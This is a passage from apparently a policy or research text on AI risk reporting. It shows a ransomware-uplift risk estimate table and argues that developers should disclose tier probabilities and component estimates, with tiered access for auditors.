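| Chance of each tier | Tier 2: 15%. Tier 3: 67%. Tier 4: 18% |
| Scenario | Ransomware attacks on small companies |
| Baseline | The same attackers without the AI model |
| Safeguards | Not counted |
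| Source | Nine experts, with best guesses from $8 million to $150 million |
| Harms left out | Deaths, espionage and attacks on infrastructure |
| Response | Handled as Tier 4 until further tests |

Reporting the probability of each tier is the most useful addition for decision-makers, because readers who weigh the two possible mistakes differently can use the probabilities to reach their own conclusions.

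A developer without a risk model can still publish a scenario for each tier and state that the tiers have no numerical limits. If it compares two systems, it should report the number of cases in each tier and the codings under which its ranking holds. For G and H, it could state that H is worse if every tier is at least five times as bad as the one below.

The developer should also publish the separate estimates behind the total, so that critics can change one and see whether the tier changes. If the chance of success with the AI model is 2.5% instead of 3%, the added damage falls from $34 million to $25 million and the tier stays the same. If each success does $2 million of damage instead of $600,000, the added damage rises to $160 million and the model belongs in Tier 4. Some of these details could help attackers, which is one reason to favour tiered disclosure, as Jackson and colleagues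 do. For example, auditors could see every estimate while the public sees only those that are safe to release.
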